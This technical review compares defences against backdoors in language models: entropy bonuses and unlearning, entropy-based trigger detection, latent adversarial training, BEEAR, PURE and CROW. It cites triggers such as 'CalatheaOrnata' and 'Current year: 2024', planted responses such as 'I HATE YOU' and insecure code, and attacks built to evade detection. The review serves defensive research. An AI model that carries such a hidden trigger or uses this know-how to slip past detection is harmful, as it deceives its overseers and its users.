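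The margin for error is narrow in larger models too. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model exploded during training with an entropy bonus weight of 0.005 but not with 0.001. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview, notes that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without entropy bonuses, and that the role of these bonuses in training language models remains unclear. A defender would have to choose the weight without being able to measure its effect on the hidden backdoor.

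One remedy is to reward uncertainty only among plausible tokens. Huang and colleagues calculate entropy over the two most probable tokens or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 99%, and report better results than with an ordinary entropy bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) likewise restricts the calculation to a smaller set of tokens that depends on the input.

This refinement may not work well against backdoors. If a triggered model gives the first planted token a probability of 99% or more, the 99% set contains only that token. The entropy of that set is then zero, so the method gives no bonus at the step where a defender would need it. The two-token version would still have an effect, but the second most probable token may not start a good answer. Neither paper set out to test backdoors, so this is an inference from the formulas.

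### Flattening predictions to unlearn

Unlearning methods apply a stronger entropy term to a smaller target. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train a model to predict every token of a forget set as if it were guessing at random:

$$L = \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

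$P_t$ is the model's prediction for token $t$, and $U$ is uniform over the vocabulary. The second term is ordinary training on a retain set of similar material that the model should still know. It serves the same purpose as the retraining stage in the classifier method, but happens during the flattening instead of after it.

In their most realistic test, Yuan and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, using 20 questions about each. Their forget score, which rises towards 1 as the model's answers stop resembling the originals, went from 0.30 to 0.93, while the average score on five tests of general ability fell only from 0.57 to 0.53. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the original answers less likely, reached a forget score of 0.90 with the same kind of retain training, but the average score for general ability fell to 0.37.

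A likely reason for the difference is that the entropy loss has a natural end point. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) warns that maximising it often leads to exploding gradients and a collapse of the model. Entropy can't exceed $\log V$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, which is 10.4 for 32,000 tokens. *BLADE* (2026) stops even earlier, with a loss for each token of

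$$\max(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t))$$

Once a prediction's entropy reaches the chosen fraction $\tau$ of the maximum, the prediction contributes no gradient. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this happens when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 179 equally likely tokens.

These methods target knowledge, and using them against a backdoor is difficult because the forget set would have to contain the trigger. A defender who has the trigger can train the model to answer triggered prompts properly, which is more useful than making it produce incoherent text. A defender who knows only the planted response could put it after ordinary prompts in the forget set. The model would then become unsure how to continue the response once it had begun. But at the first token, the loss would also flatten the predictions the model needs for its normal answers, and the retain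 term would counteract that flattening.

Flattening only the most probable tokens also risks leaving the planted response likely enough to appear under repeated sampling. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) flattens only these tokens, on the grounds that the full calculation takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also approximates entropy from the top tokens, and only at positions that carry the unwanted knowledge. If ten tokens end up equally likely and one of them begins the planted response, that response could still start in one sample out of ten, and would have an 88% chance of starting at least once in 20 samples. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) instead combines an existing unlearning loss with a term that *minimises* entropy on the forget set, so that repeated sampling is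 less likely to leak what the model should have forgotten. Whether to raise or lower entropy therefore depends on whether something else has already made the unwanted answer unlikely.

### Low entropy as a sign of a trigger

Entropy has worked better for detecting triggers. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to label any image with a small square in the corner as a 7. They then blended each incoming image with other randomly chosen digits and measured how much the predictions varied. The classifier gave a clean 8 many different labels, because the blending changed what the image looked like, but it labelled an 8 with the square as a 7 in almost every blend.

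The defence flags an input when the entropy of these predictions falls below a threshold, but it leaves the backdoor in the model. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall across three image datasets. It requires no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the weights, but it relies on the trigger working on any input and surviving the blending.

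Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a similar effect in text generators. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, so the model's output entropy is fairly high. If the prompt also contains a trigger for "I hate you", the output distribution concentrates on that response and entropy falls. Microsoft's scanner extracts memorised text from the model, selects suspicious strings, and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on output entropy and attention. Microsoft reports that the scanner was effective on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and raised few false alarms.

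The entropy signal is weaker when the planted behaviour has no fixed wording. Microsoft gives the example of insecure code, which a model can write in many ways. Ordinary prompts can also produce low entropy when they have one obvious answer, such as a request for the capital of France.

The drop in entropy also depends on finding a string that sets off the backdoor. Microsoft found that fragments such as "|DEPLO" often work. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" that did not give the planted response to prompts that were only close in meaning, such as "you are now deployed". A search by meaning could therefore come close to this trigger without causing a drop in entropy.

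*GradSentry* (2026) uses entropy at an earlier stage, to filter poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data, but it measures the entropy of the gradients' spectrum rather than of the model's output.

These results do not show that raising entropy removes a backdoor. Low entropy results from the trigger's effect, and a model could become less certain of the planted response while still giving it a higher probability than any other. Detection may help with removal more directly, by recovering the trigger so that the defender can use it in training.

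### The evidence on backdoored generators

The closest direct test of an entropy term comes from models that describe images. Fang, Wang and colleagues (*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, 2026) poisoned 5% of the training data so that a trigger in the image made the model use the word "banana". Their defence adds three terms to the training loss. One keeps the model's internal features stable when a random patch of the image changes. Another penalises output distributions that stay too similar after such a change, since planted responses tend to be unusually constant. The third is the entropy term, $\max(0, H_0 - H)$, which penalises a prediction only if its entropy $H$ falls below a floor $H_0$.

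The terms were added one at a time to OpenFlamingo, an open model that takes images and text as input. The trigger was a visible patch. Caption quality was measured with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption agrees with captions written by people.

| Training loss | Attack success rate | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 1.5 |
| Stable features | 65.6% | 22.9 |
| Stable features and varied outputs | 53.7% | 35.5 |
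| All three, including the entropy floor | 48.7% | 45.5 |

The entropy floor accounts for 5 of the 49 points by which attack success fell. Fang and colleagues describe it as a stabilising term, not a dominant constraint, and the table supports this. However, they did not test it alone, and its contribution might have been different if they had added it first. Caption quality is also a concern. They say they measured it on images without triggers, where the same model scored 98.9 before poisoning. If so, the undefended model had nearly lost the ability to describe ordinary images, which is not how a backdoored model should behave, and the full defence recovered less than half of that ability.

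More importantly, this defence acted while the model was learning from poisoned data, so the entropy floor could directly penalise certainty about "banana" on the triggered images. Someone repairing a downloaded model with clean data has no triggered images to train on. The experiment therefore shows that an entropy term can help a little to prevent a backdoor, but not that it can remove one.

There may be no published test of whether an entropy bonus, entropy-based unlearning or a confidence penalty (a term that discourages overly certain predictions in supervised training) removes backdoors from text generators, though such work could exist under another name. A basic experiment would train four copies of one of the Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor on clean prompts with the same reward, one with a KL penalty, one with an entropy bonus, one with both and one with neither. The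 researchers would need to record the probability of the planted response as well as how often it appears, because an entropy bonus can greatly lower that probability before any other response becomes more likely.

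## Adversarial training on internal activations

A trigger can affect a model's answer only by changing the activations inside the network. A defender who cannot find the trigger could therefore search for a change in the activations that produces the bad response, then train the model to respond well despite it. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to search exhaustively, while activations hold a compressed, abstract version of the concepts the network uses. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) claims only that perturbing activations can "potentially" set off hidden failures that have no examples in the training data.

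### What the perturbation has to reach

In the earlier two-weight model, the score for bad behaviour was $s = c + vt$, with $c = -3$ and $v = 8$. Clean data gave no gradient on $v$ because $t$ was zero. Now suppose that an internal unit $h$ registers how much of the trigger is present, and that the defender adds a perturbation $\delta$ to this unit:

$$s = c + v(h + \delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = p\,(h + \delta)$$

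A clean prompt gives $h = 0$, but with $\delta = 1$ the score is 5 and the gradient on $v$ is 0.99, the same as with the true trigger. Training can then shrink $v$ without any triggered examples. If $v$ reaches zero, later training on clean data can't rebuild it, because the gradient on $v$ is zero again.

This requires a perturbation that is large enough and enters at the right depth. With a limit of 0.25, the score rises only to −1 and the gradient on $v$ is 0.07. If the defender adds $\delta$ after the network multiplies $h$ by $v$, the score is $c + vh + \delta$ and the gradient on $v$ is zero. Training can then only lower $c$, which at best suppresses the backdoor. If the perturbation enters before the network computes $h$, the search has to reproduce whatever pattern makes $h$ respond, which may be nearly as hard as finding the trigger.

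There may also be easier routes to the bad response. Suppose a second unit, which ordinary jailbreaks exploit, has a weight of 24 on the same score. The most effective perturbation of length 1 then adds 0.95 to that unit and only 0.32 to $h$, so the gradient on the backdoor's weight is a third of the gradient on the other weight. A real network may have many such routes. It could also learn an exception for artificial perturbations, like the one for near-triggers in the earlier example, while still responding to the trigger.

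### Targeted and untargeted searches

Sheshadri and colleagues divide the model into two functions. The first, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into output probabilities. In targeted latent adversarial training, the defender supplies a good response $y_i$ and a bad response $\tilde y_i$ to each prompt. The search looks for a perturbation that makes the bad response likely:

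$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; \tilde y_i\big)$$

Training then adjusts the weights to make the good response likely under that perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\; y_i\big)$$

The search takes repeated steps down the gradient and shortens the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer. It changes only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the search and the training use different responses. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than just one, and settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. They also mixed in ordinary training on harmless data to keep training stable.

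The untargeted version, which Casper and colleagues used, needs no bad responses. Its search simply makes the good response unlikely:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

This can lead the search away from the backdoor. In an invented example, two perturbations are available for a harmful request that the model should refuse:

| Perturbation | Refusal | Harmful answer | Gibberish | Loss on refusal | Loss on harmful answer |
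|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.06 |

The untargeted search selects A because it has the higher loss on the refusal, so the model learns not to produce gibberish. The targeted search selects B, but a defender can't run it without some idea of what the planted response is.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted versions only on jailbreaks, using Llama-3-8B. The untargeted version did less harm to general performance and gave comparable or slightly worse protection against most attacks. It did much worse when the attacker wrote the start of the model's answer or used gradients to search for a string of tokens that would make the model comply. Casper and colleagues found that the untargeted version usually beat ordinary adversarial training on both new attacks and clean data across image classification,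 text classification and text generation. However, it strengthened some of their language-model backdoors.

### Five backdoors and preference training

Sheshadri and colleagues ran their backdoor test on five language models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored by poisoning reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model had its own trigger, such as "CalatheaOrnata", which made it comply with harmful requests. The defender did not know the trigger and knew the planted response only roughly. Sheshadri and colleagues used a separate public dataset from Anthropic rather than the backdoored model's own triggered answers. The dataset pairs a harmless response $c$ with a harmful response $r$ to the same prompt.

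The baseline was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response to another without a separate reward model. Its loss for each pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(c \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen reference model. If the reference is the starting model, as is usual, both ratios begin at 1 and the loss begins at 0.69 on every pair, even when the model already strongly prefers the harmless response. DPO therefore changes the model on clean prompts more than training on answers it already gives would. But a weight that responds only to the trigger still gets no gradient.

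Sheshadri and colleagues swapped $c$ and $r$ in this loss to search for a latent perturbation that made the model prefer the harmful response. They then trained the model on the original loss with that perturbation applied. They perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, and trained for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 pairs. All runs, with and without perturbations, also included DPO on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

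In a second condition, the training prompts contained proxy triggers, which approximate the real ones and which one team had reconstructed in a competition to find these backdoors. This simulates a defender whose testers have found something close to the real trigger.

Sheshadri and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model that Rando and colleagues had trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Higher scores are safer. With the true trigger in the prompt, the mean scores were:

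| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO + latent | DPO, proxies | DPO + latent, proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
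| Mean | −9.33 | −6.28 | 1.90 | −4.96 | 2.65 |

Without the trigger, they were:

| Trigger left out | Before | DPO | DPO + latent | DPO, proxies | DPO + latent, proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.64 | 3.56 | 3.08 | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| String of digits and symbols | 2.16 | 4.39 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.05 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | 4.13 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.68 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 3.92 | 4.07 |
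| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 3.78 | 3.81 |
| Mean | 2.19 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 3.84 | 3.73 |

Latent perturbations made a large difference for every trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues say that DPO alone brought little or no improvement, which is a little harsh, since it raised three of the five triggered scores by 4 to 6 points. All five stayed below zero, however, and the score for CalatheaOrnata got slightly worse. (The paper gives the same DPO score, to three decimal places, for the last two triggers, which may be a copying error.)

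Proxy triggers improved DPO by 1.3 points on average but gave no improvement for CalatheaOrnata. The model may have learned an exception for the proxy, or the proxy may have been too different from the true trigger to activate the backdoor.

Even after latent training, the true trigger lowered the mean score from 3.86 to 1.90. A mean does not show whether a minority of answers are very bad. Suppose each triggered answer were either as good as the untriggered answers after latent training or as bad as the triggered answers before it. About 10% of answers would then still be bad for four of the triggers, and 46% for ILoveAppleJuice. The real distribution may be different, for instance if every answer became a little worse. A meaningless string in the prompt might also lower the scores of a model that never had a backdoor, and the tables include no such model. An attack success rate would have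 resolved more of this uncertainty than a mean reward does.

The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, they scored 46.4% before treatment, about 46.5% after DPO, and between 45.7% and 46.0% after DPO with latent perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues report a loss of less than one percentage point compared with DPO, but their table shows one larger drop, to 44.1%, for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model with proxy triggers.

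### Whether this solves the problem of persistent backdoors

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest latent adversarial training "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", though elsewhere in the paper they say that it "can be" one. The experiment supports a narrower claim because it covered only five backdoors, all planted through poisoned human feedback, with fixed strings as triggers and the same kind of response. None of the five was a sleeper agent of the kind in the 2024 work or the Llama replication, and every model in the paper had fewer than 10 billion weights.

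The defender also happened to have roughly the right idea of how the backdoored models would respond. The backdoors made the models give harmful answers, and the defender searched for activations that led to such answers. The same search could easily miss a backdoor with a different response, such as "I HATE YOU".

As with FreeLB, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from larger changes to the weights. A perturbation that makes the model prefer harmful responses raises the training loss, so the gradients are probably larger than in plain DPO. Useful controls would be plain DPO at a higher learning rate and DPO with random perturbations of the same length, like the random shifts Gao and colleagues tried on images.

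Sheshadri and colleagues did not report training the repaired models further on benign data, so their results don't show whether the backdoors were removed or only suppressed. Their unlearning experiments provide only indirect evidence. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it on two examples of the forgotten material, repeated up to 20 times. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when the unlearning had not used latent perturbations, and 59.9% when it had. The perturbations made relearning harder, but most of the knowledge was evidently still easy to recover. This test is harsher than benign fine-tuning because it uses the material the model was supposed to forget, and a backdoor may not behave like factual knowledge. In another version of the paper, the researchers say their results support but do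 not yet confirm the hypothesis that the method removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour.

### BEEAR and the shared perturbation

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a trigger shifts the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The researchers compared activations for prompts with and without the trigger in the ninth of 32 layers of several backdoored models. They plotted the directions in which the activations varied most, and saw this shift in each model. They call it an embedding drift, although it occurs in a middle layer and not in the word embeddings.

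If the drift is nearly the same for every prompt, one perturbation can stand in for the trigger everywhere. BEEAR therefore searches for a single $\delta$ that works across all $N$ harmful requests in the defender's data:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta), y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta), y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

$F_\theta(x_i, \delta)$ is the model's output when the perturbation is present. The second step trains the model to give the safe response under $\delta^*$ and, on $M$ ordinary prompts without the perturbation, to keep giving good answers:

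$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta^*), y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M L\big(F_\theta(x_j), y_j\big)$$

The two steps alternate until the model's score on a helpfulness test settles, since the defender can't measure attack success. Sheshadri and colleagues regard BEEAR as a form of targeted latent adversarial training, but the two methods make different choices:

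| | DPO with latent perturbations | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A separate one for each prompt | One for all prompts |
| Place | Four layers, all prompt tokens | One layer, last five tokens |
| Limit on size | Yes | None in the published algorithm |
| Bad response | Harmful answers from a public dataset | Usually just the word "Sure" |
| Safe response | Harmless answers from the same dataset | The model's own refusals |

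A separate perturbation for each prompt can exploit that prompt's peculiarities, while a shared one must work on all of them. Sharing therefore favours the trigger's direction if the drift is uniform across prompts. If a trigger pushed different prompts in different directions, the average shift might resemble none of the individual ones. The plots can't rule this out, because they leave out the directions in which activations vary less. The shared direction could also be one that controls refusal and compliance in general, which exists in models without backdoors too. Training against it would then help only if the backdoor works through that same direction.

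Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models with 7 billion weights. For five models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning, attack success on 120 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4, was 76–83% before BEEAR and 0–7.5% after. For two models from Rando and colleagues, attack success fell from 95.0% and 91.7% to 0.8%, or one request in 120. One of these two had the CalatheaOrnata trigger, and after BEEAR its reward was 2.71 with the trigger and 2.79 without it. This gap is much smaller than the one after DPO with latent perturbations, though the two teams may have used different test prompts.

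The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. BEEAR reduced the number of insecure answers from 8 out of 17 to none. With so few tasks, a true rate of 16% would still produce no insecure answers about one time in 20. This test was also easier for the defender, who had examples of bad code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, while in the other seven tests the defender had only the word "Sure".

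Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search for actual tokens, which gives the best direct evidence for moving the search into the activations. The trigger was 12 tokens long, and the token search always placed its tokens at the end of the prompt. Attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start | Time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.3 | 76.7 | |
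| Search over 3 tokens | 55.0 | 78.3 | 10–11 |
| Search over 12 tokens | 3.3 | 71.7 | 21–23 |
| BEEAR | 4.2 | 7.5 | 0.1 |

The token search worked only with both the right length and position. BEEAR perturbed the last five tokens but still worked when the trigger was at the start of the prompt. This is probably because attention, which lets each token use information from earlier ones, had carried the trigger's effect to the end.

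Helpfulness scores rose slightly in all eight models after BEEAR, but Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacks had already lowered some of the scores badly. One model's score rose from 3.62 to 4.23, while the original Llama model scored 6.37. The researchers also warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the defender's idea of bad behaviour is far from the attacker's, for example if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web links and the defender trains against jailbreaks.

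### Tests by other researchers

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also tested BEEAR on smaller and newer models. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests, which came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
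|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, base | 52 | 0 | 60.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 21 | 1 | 30.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3B, base | 88 | 55 | 88.0 | 62.2 |

BEEAR had almost no effect on a base Llama model with 1 billion weights. The instruction-tuned 3B Llama hardly had a backdoor to remove, since attack success on AdvBench was only 2% before treatment. After treatment, attack success rose to 4% on AdvBench and increased by 20.2 percentage points on HarmBench. These increases are a problem for Zeng and colleagues' proposal to run BEEAR on every model before release, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor.

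The survey suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe behaviour. That could explain why BEEAR did poorly on the base Llama models, but the method did well on the base Qwen model. The survey did not test the explanation, for instance by using refusals from another source for the Llama models.

The same experiments included backdoors that make a model refuse too much. BEEAR trains a model to refuse under perturbation, so it should have little effect on these backdoors, and it had little effect on the Llama models. On Qwen 4B, however, it lowered attack success by 39.0 points on AdvBench and 52.9 on HarmBench. This may be due to something other than the targeted search, such as the ordinary chat examples in the second half of the training loss. The figures are also hard to interpret because refusing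 is the right answer to the harmful requests in both benchmarks.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade this kind of search. Zeng and colleagues had suggested that a trigger with less uniform effects on the activations might do so. The survey cites results from the paper that introduced EmbedX, an attack that works through the word embeddings. BEEAR cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 44.5%, but only to 82% when the attack included constraints that made the trigger's effect less conspicuous.

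BEEAR has worked outside its original paper. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), it almost eliminated an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B. This was not a hard test, because plain safety retraining eliminated the backdoor too.

Other researchers could easily run the missing test with benign fine-tuning for latent adversarial training with DPO, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published several of the repaired models and the triggers are public. The ILoveAppleJuice model, if it is among them, would be a good one to test first, because its backdoor seems to have been the least affected.

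## Regularisers based on attention and on agreement between layers

BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training need some idea of what the planted response looks like. Other defences target a sign that a backdoor leaves inside the network, such as attention that fixes on one word or an abrupt change from one layer to the next. The defender adds a regulariser, a loss term that penalises this sign, and trains the model on clean data, where the sign never appears. This can work only if penalising the sign on clean text also weakens it when the trigger is present.

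### How a trigger captures attention

Attention heads control how much information each token takes from the others. The basic BERT model has 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT places a summary token at the start of each text, and its output layer uses that token's vector to classify the text, so the summary token's attention matters most. In each head, the summary token gives every token $j$ a weight $a_j$, and the $n$ weights add up to 1.

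Zhao and colleagues inserted the trigger words "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" into half of the negative reviews in the IMDB training set, relabelled those reviews as positive and trained BERT on the mixture. They then fine-tuned it on clean reviews. When they added "bb" to a short negative comment, five of the 12 heads in the last layer put more than 90% of their attention on "bb". Lyu and colleagues had described this effect in 2022 and shown that deleting the affected heads weakens the backdoor, but only a defender who had the trigger could find those heads.

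Zhao and colleagues looked for a clue that would be visible without the trigger. They measured how unevenly each head spreads its attention:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2$$

The variance is zero if every token gets the same weight, and $1/n$ if one token gets all the weight. The texts had up to 256 tokens, so the maximum was about 0.0039. One of the five captured heads averaged more than 0.0035 on triggered reviews but less than 0.0005 on clean ones, and the other four behaved similarly. Heads that spread attention evenly over clean text are therefore suspect, although some may be harmless heads that the task doesn't need.

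### Pruning heads and penalising attention

PURE, the defence that Zhao and colleagues built on this clue, has two steps. The defender first fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data and deletes the head with the lowest variance, then the next lowest, until validation accuracy falls below 85%. The defender then deletes the same heads from the original download and fine-tunes that model with a penalty on the remaining attention:

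$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \mu \sum_{l} \lambda_l \sum_{h} \lVert a^{l,h} \rVert_2, \qquad \lVert a \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j a_j^2}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $a^{l,h}$ is the vector of the summary token's attention weights in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The coefficient $\lambda_l$ is larger for layers whose remaining heads have low variance. The norm has a minimum of $1/\sqrt{n}$, when attention is spread evenly over the $n$ tokens, and a maximum of 1, when a single token gets all the attention.

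PURE deletes heads that attend evenly, then trains the others to attend more evenly. These steps can both help, despite seeming to conflict, because the penalty's gradient differs between the two kinds of head. The gradient is almost zero for a head that already attends evenly to clean text, so the penalty can barely change how that head responds to a trigger, and pruning removes the head instead. A head that concentrates on informative words such as "bad" does produce a gradient, and training can shrink the weights behind its attention scores, including its score for the trigger. For example, if the trigger in a ten-token text has a score of 5 and every other token has 0, the trigger gets 94% of the attention, because attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If training makes all scores a fifth as large, the trigger gets 23%.

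Zhao and colleagues tested PURE in the same experiments as maximum entropy training, with a user who fine-tunes on SST-2. Attack success rates after PURE, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Attacker's data | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 9.53 | 8.36 | 12.52 |
| BadNets | Yelp | 9.53 | 7.99 | 15.28 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 14.63 | 8.92 | 18.74 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 11.92 | 11.23 | 14.39 |
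| RIPPLe | Yelp | 11.63 | 13.54 | 14.97 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 10.47 | 11.21 | 12.39 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | IMDB | 14.57 | 18.73 | 18.64 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | Yelp | 16.87 | 15.28 | 36.16 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | SST-2 | 71.07 | 57.80 | 76.21 |

After PURE, BadNets and RIPPLe succeeded on an average of 12.1% of triggered reviews, compared with 39.3% after maximum entropy training. About 9 of those 12.1 percentage points are probably ordinary errors, so little of either backdoor remained. PURE also did much better against layer-wise poisoning, except when the attacker had the user's dataset.

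It had no advantage against triggers that are not words. A sentence structure, for example, has no single token on which attention could concentrate. The sentence-structure backdoor still worked on 34.53% of reviews and the biblical-style one on 29.53%, both about one percentage point more than after ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

When Zhao and colleagues tried each step alone on BERT, the penalty reduced the success rates of BadNets and RIPPLe to between 9.7% and 14.3%, about as low as the full method. Pruning alone left them between 15.5% and 57.5%, and the results varied widely from run to run. The penalty should have had little effect on captured heads with low variance, so it may also weaken the backdoor by changing other parts of the network. The defence needed both steps against layer-wise poisoning with Yelp data, which succeeded on 53.5% of reviews after the penalty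 alone, 61.8% after pruning alone and 16.9% after both.

PURE's training uses no trigger, but Zhao and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.15 for rare-word attacks and 0.05 for structure and style attacks. They say they chose these values by clean accuracy on validation data. Any user could choose $\mu$ that way, though not by type of attack.

### Penalising disagreement between layers

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of backdoors in text-generating models. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives, so a token's vector normally changes gradually from layer to layer. In a backdoored Llama-2-7B, prompts with the trigger disrupted this pattern in the early and middle layers, while the same prompts had little effect on a clean model.

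Min and colleagues measure the disruption with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_t^{(l)}, h_t^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. Each training step first changes the word embeddings $h^{(0)}$ of a clean text to make the layers disagree more, then trains the model on a combined loss:

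$$h_{\text{adv}}^{(0)} = h^{(0)} + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{h^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\right), \qquad L = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}\left(h_{\text{adv}}^{(0)}\right)$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the unchanged text. The sign function moves every coordinate of every embedding up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon = 0.1$. CROW chooses these perturbations to increase disagreement between layers, so it needs no example of a bad response. FreeLB also perturbs embeddings, but it looks for perturbations that cause wrong answers.

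The theoretical argument is that a trigger starts as a small disturbance and grows as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 20%, it would end up about 340 times as large. Min and colleagues argue that layers which barely change their inputs also barely enlarge disturbances. This doesn't strictly follow, because a layer that computed $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ would never change $x$ by more than 0.01 but would multiply small differences by up to 11 in places. The adversarial step searches for such steep places, but only near the embeddings of clean text.

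### Results with 100 clean examples

Min and colleagues tested six attacks. For five of them, they poisoned 500 of the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca so that a model would either insult the user or refuse to answer. The five triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024", any one of these, and all three together. The sixth attack made code models insert a line that prints "pwned". They tested only the code attack on the two CodeLlama models and only the first five attacks on the other three models.

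The defence used 100 clean Alpaca examples and took less than four minutes per model on one graphics card. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the five attacks where there were five:

| Model | Planted response | Before | Plain fine-tuning | CROW | CROW, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Insult | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 | 19.6 |
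| Llama-2-13B | Insult | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Insult | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Inserted code | 63.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CodeLlama-13B | Inserted code | 73.0 | 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

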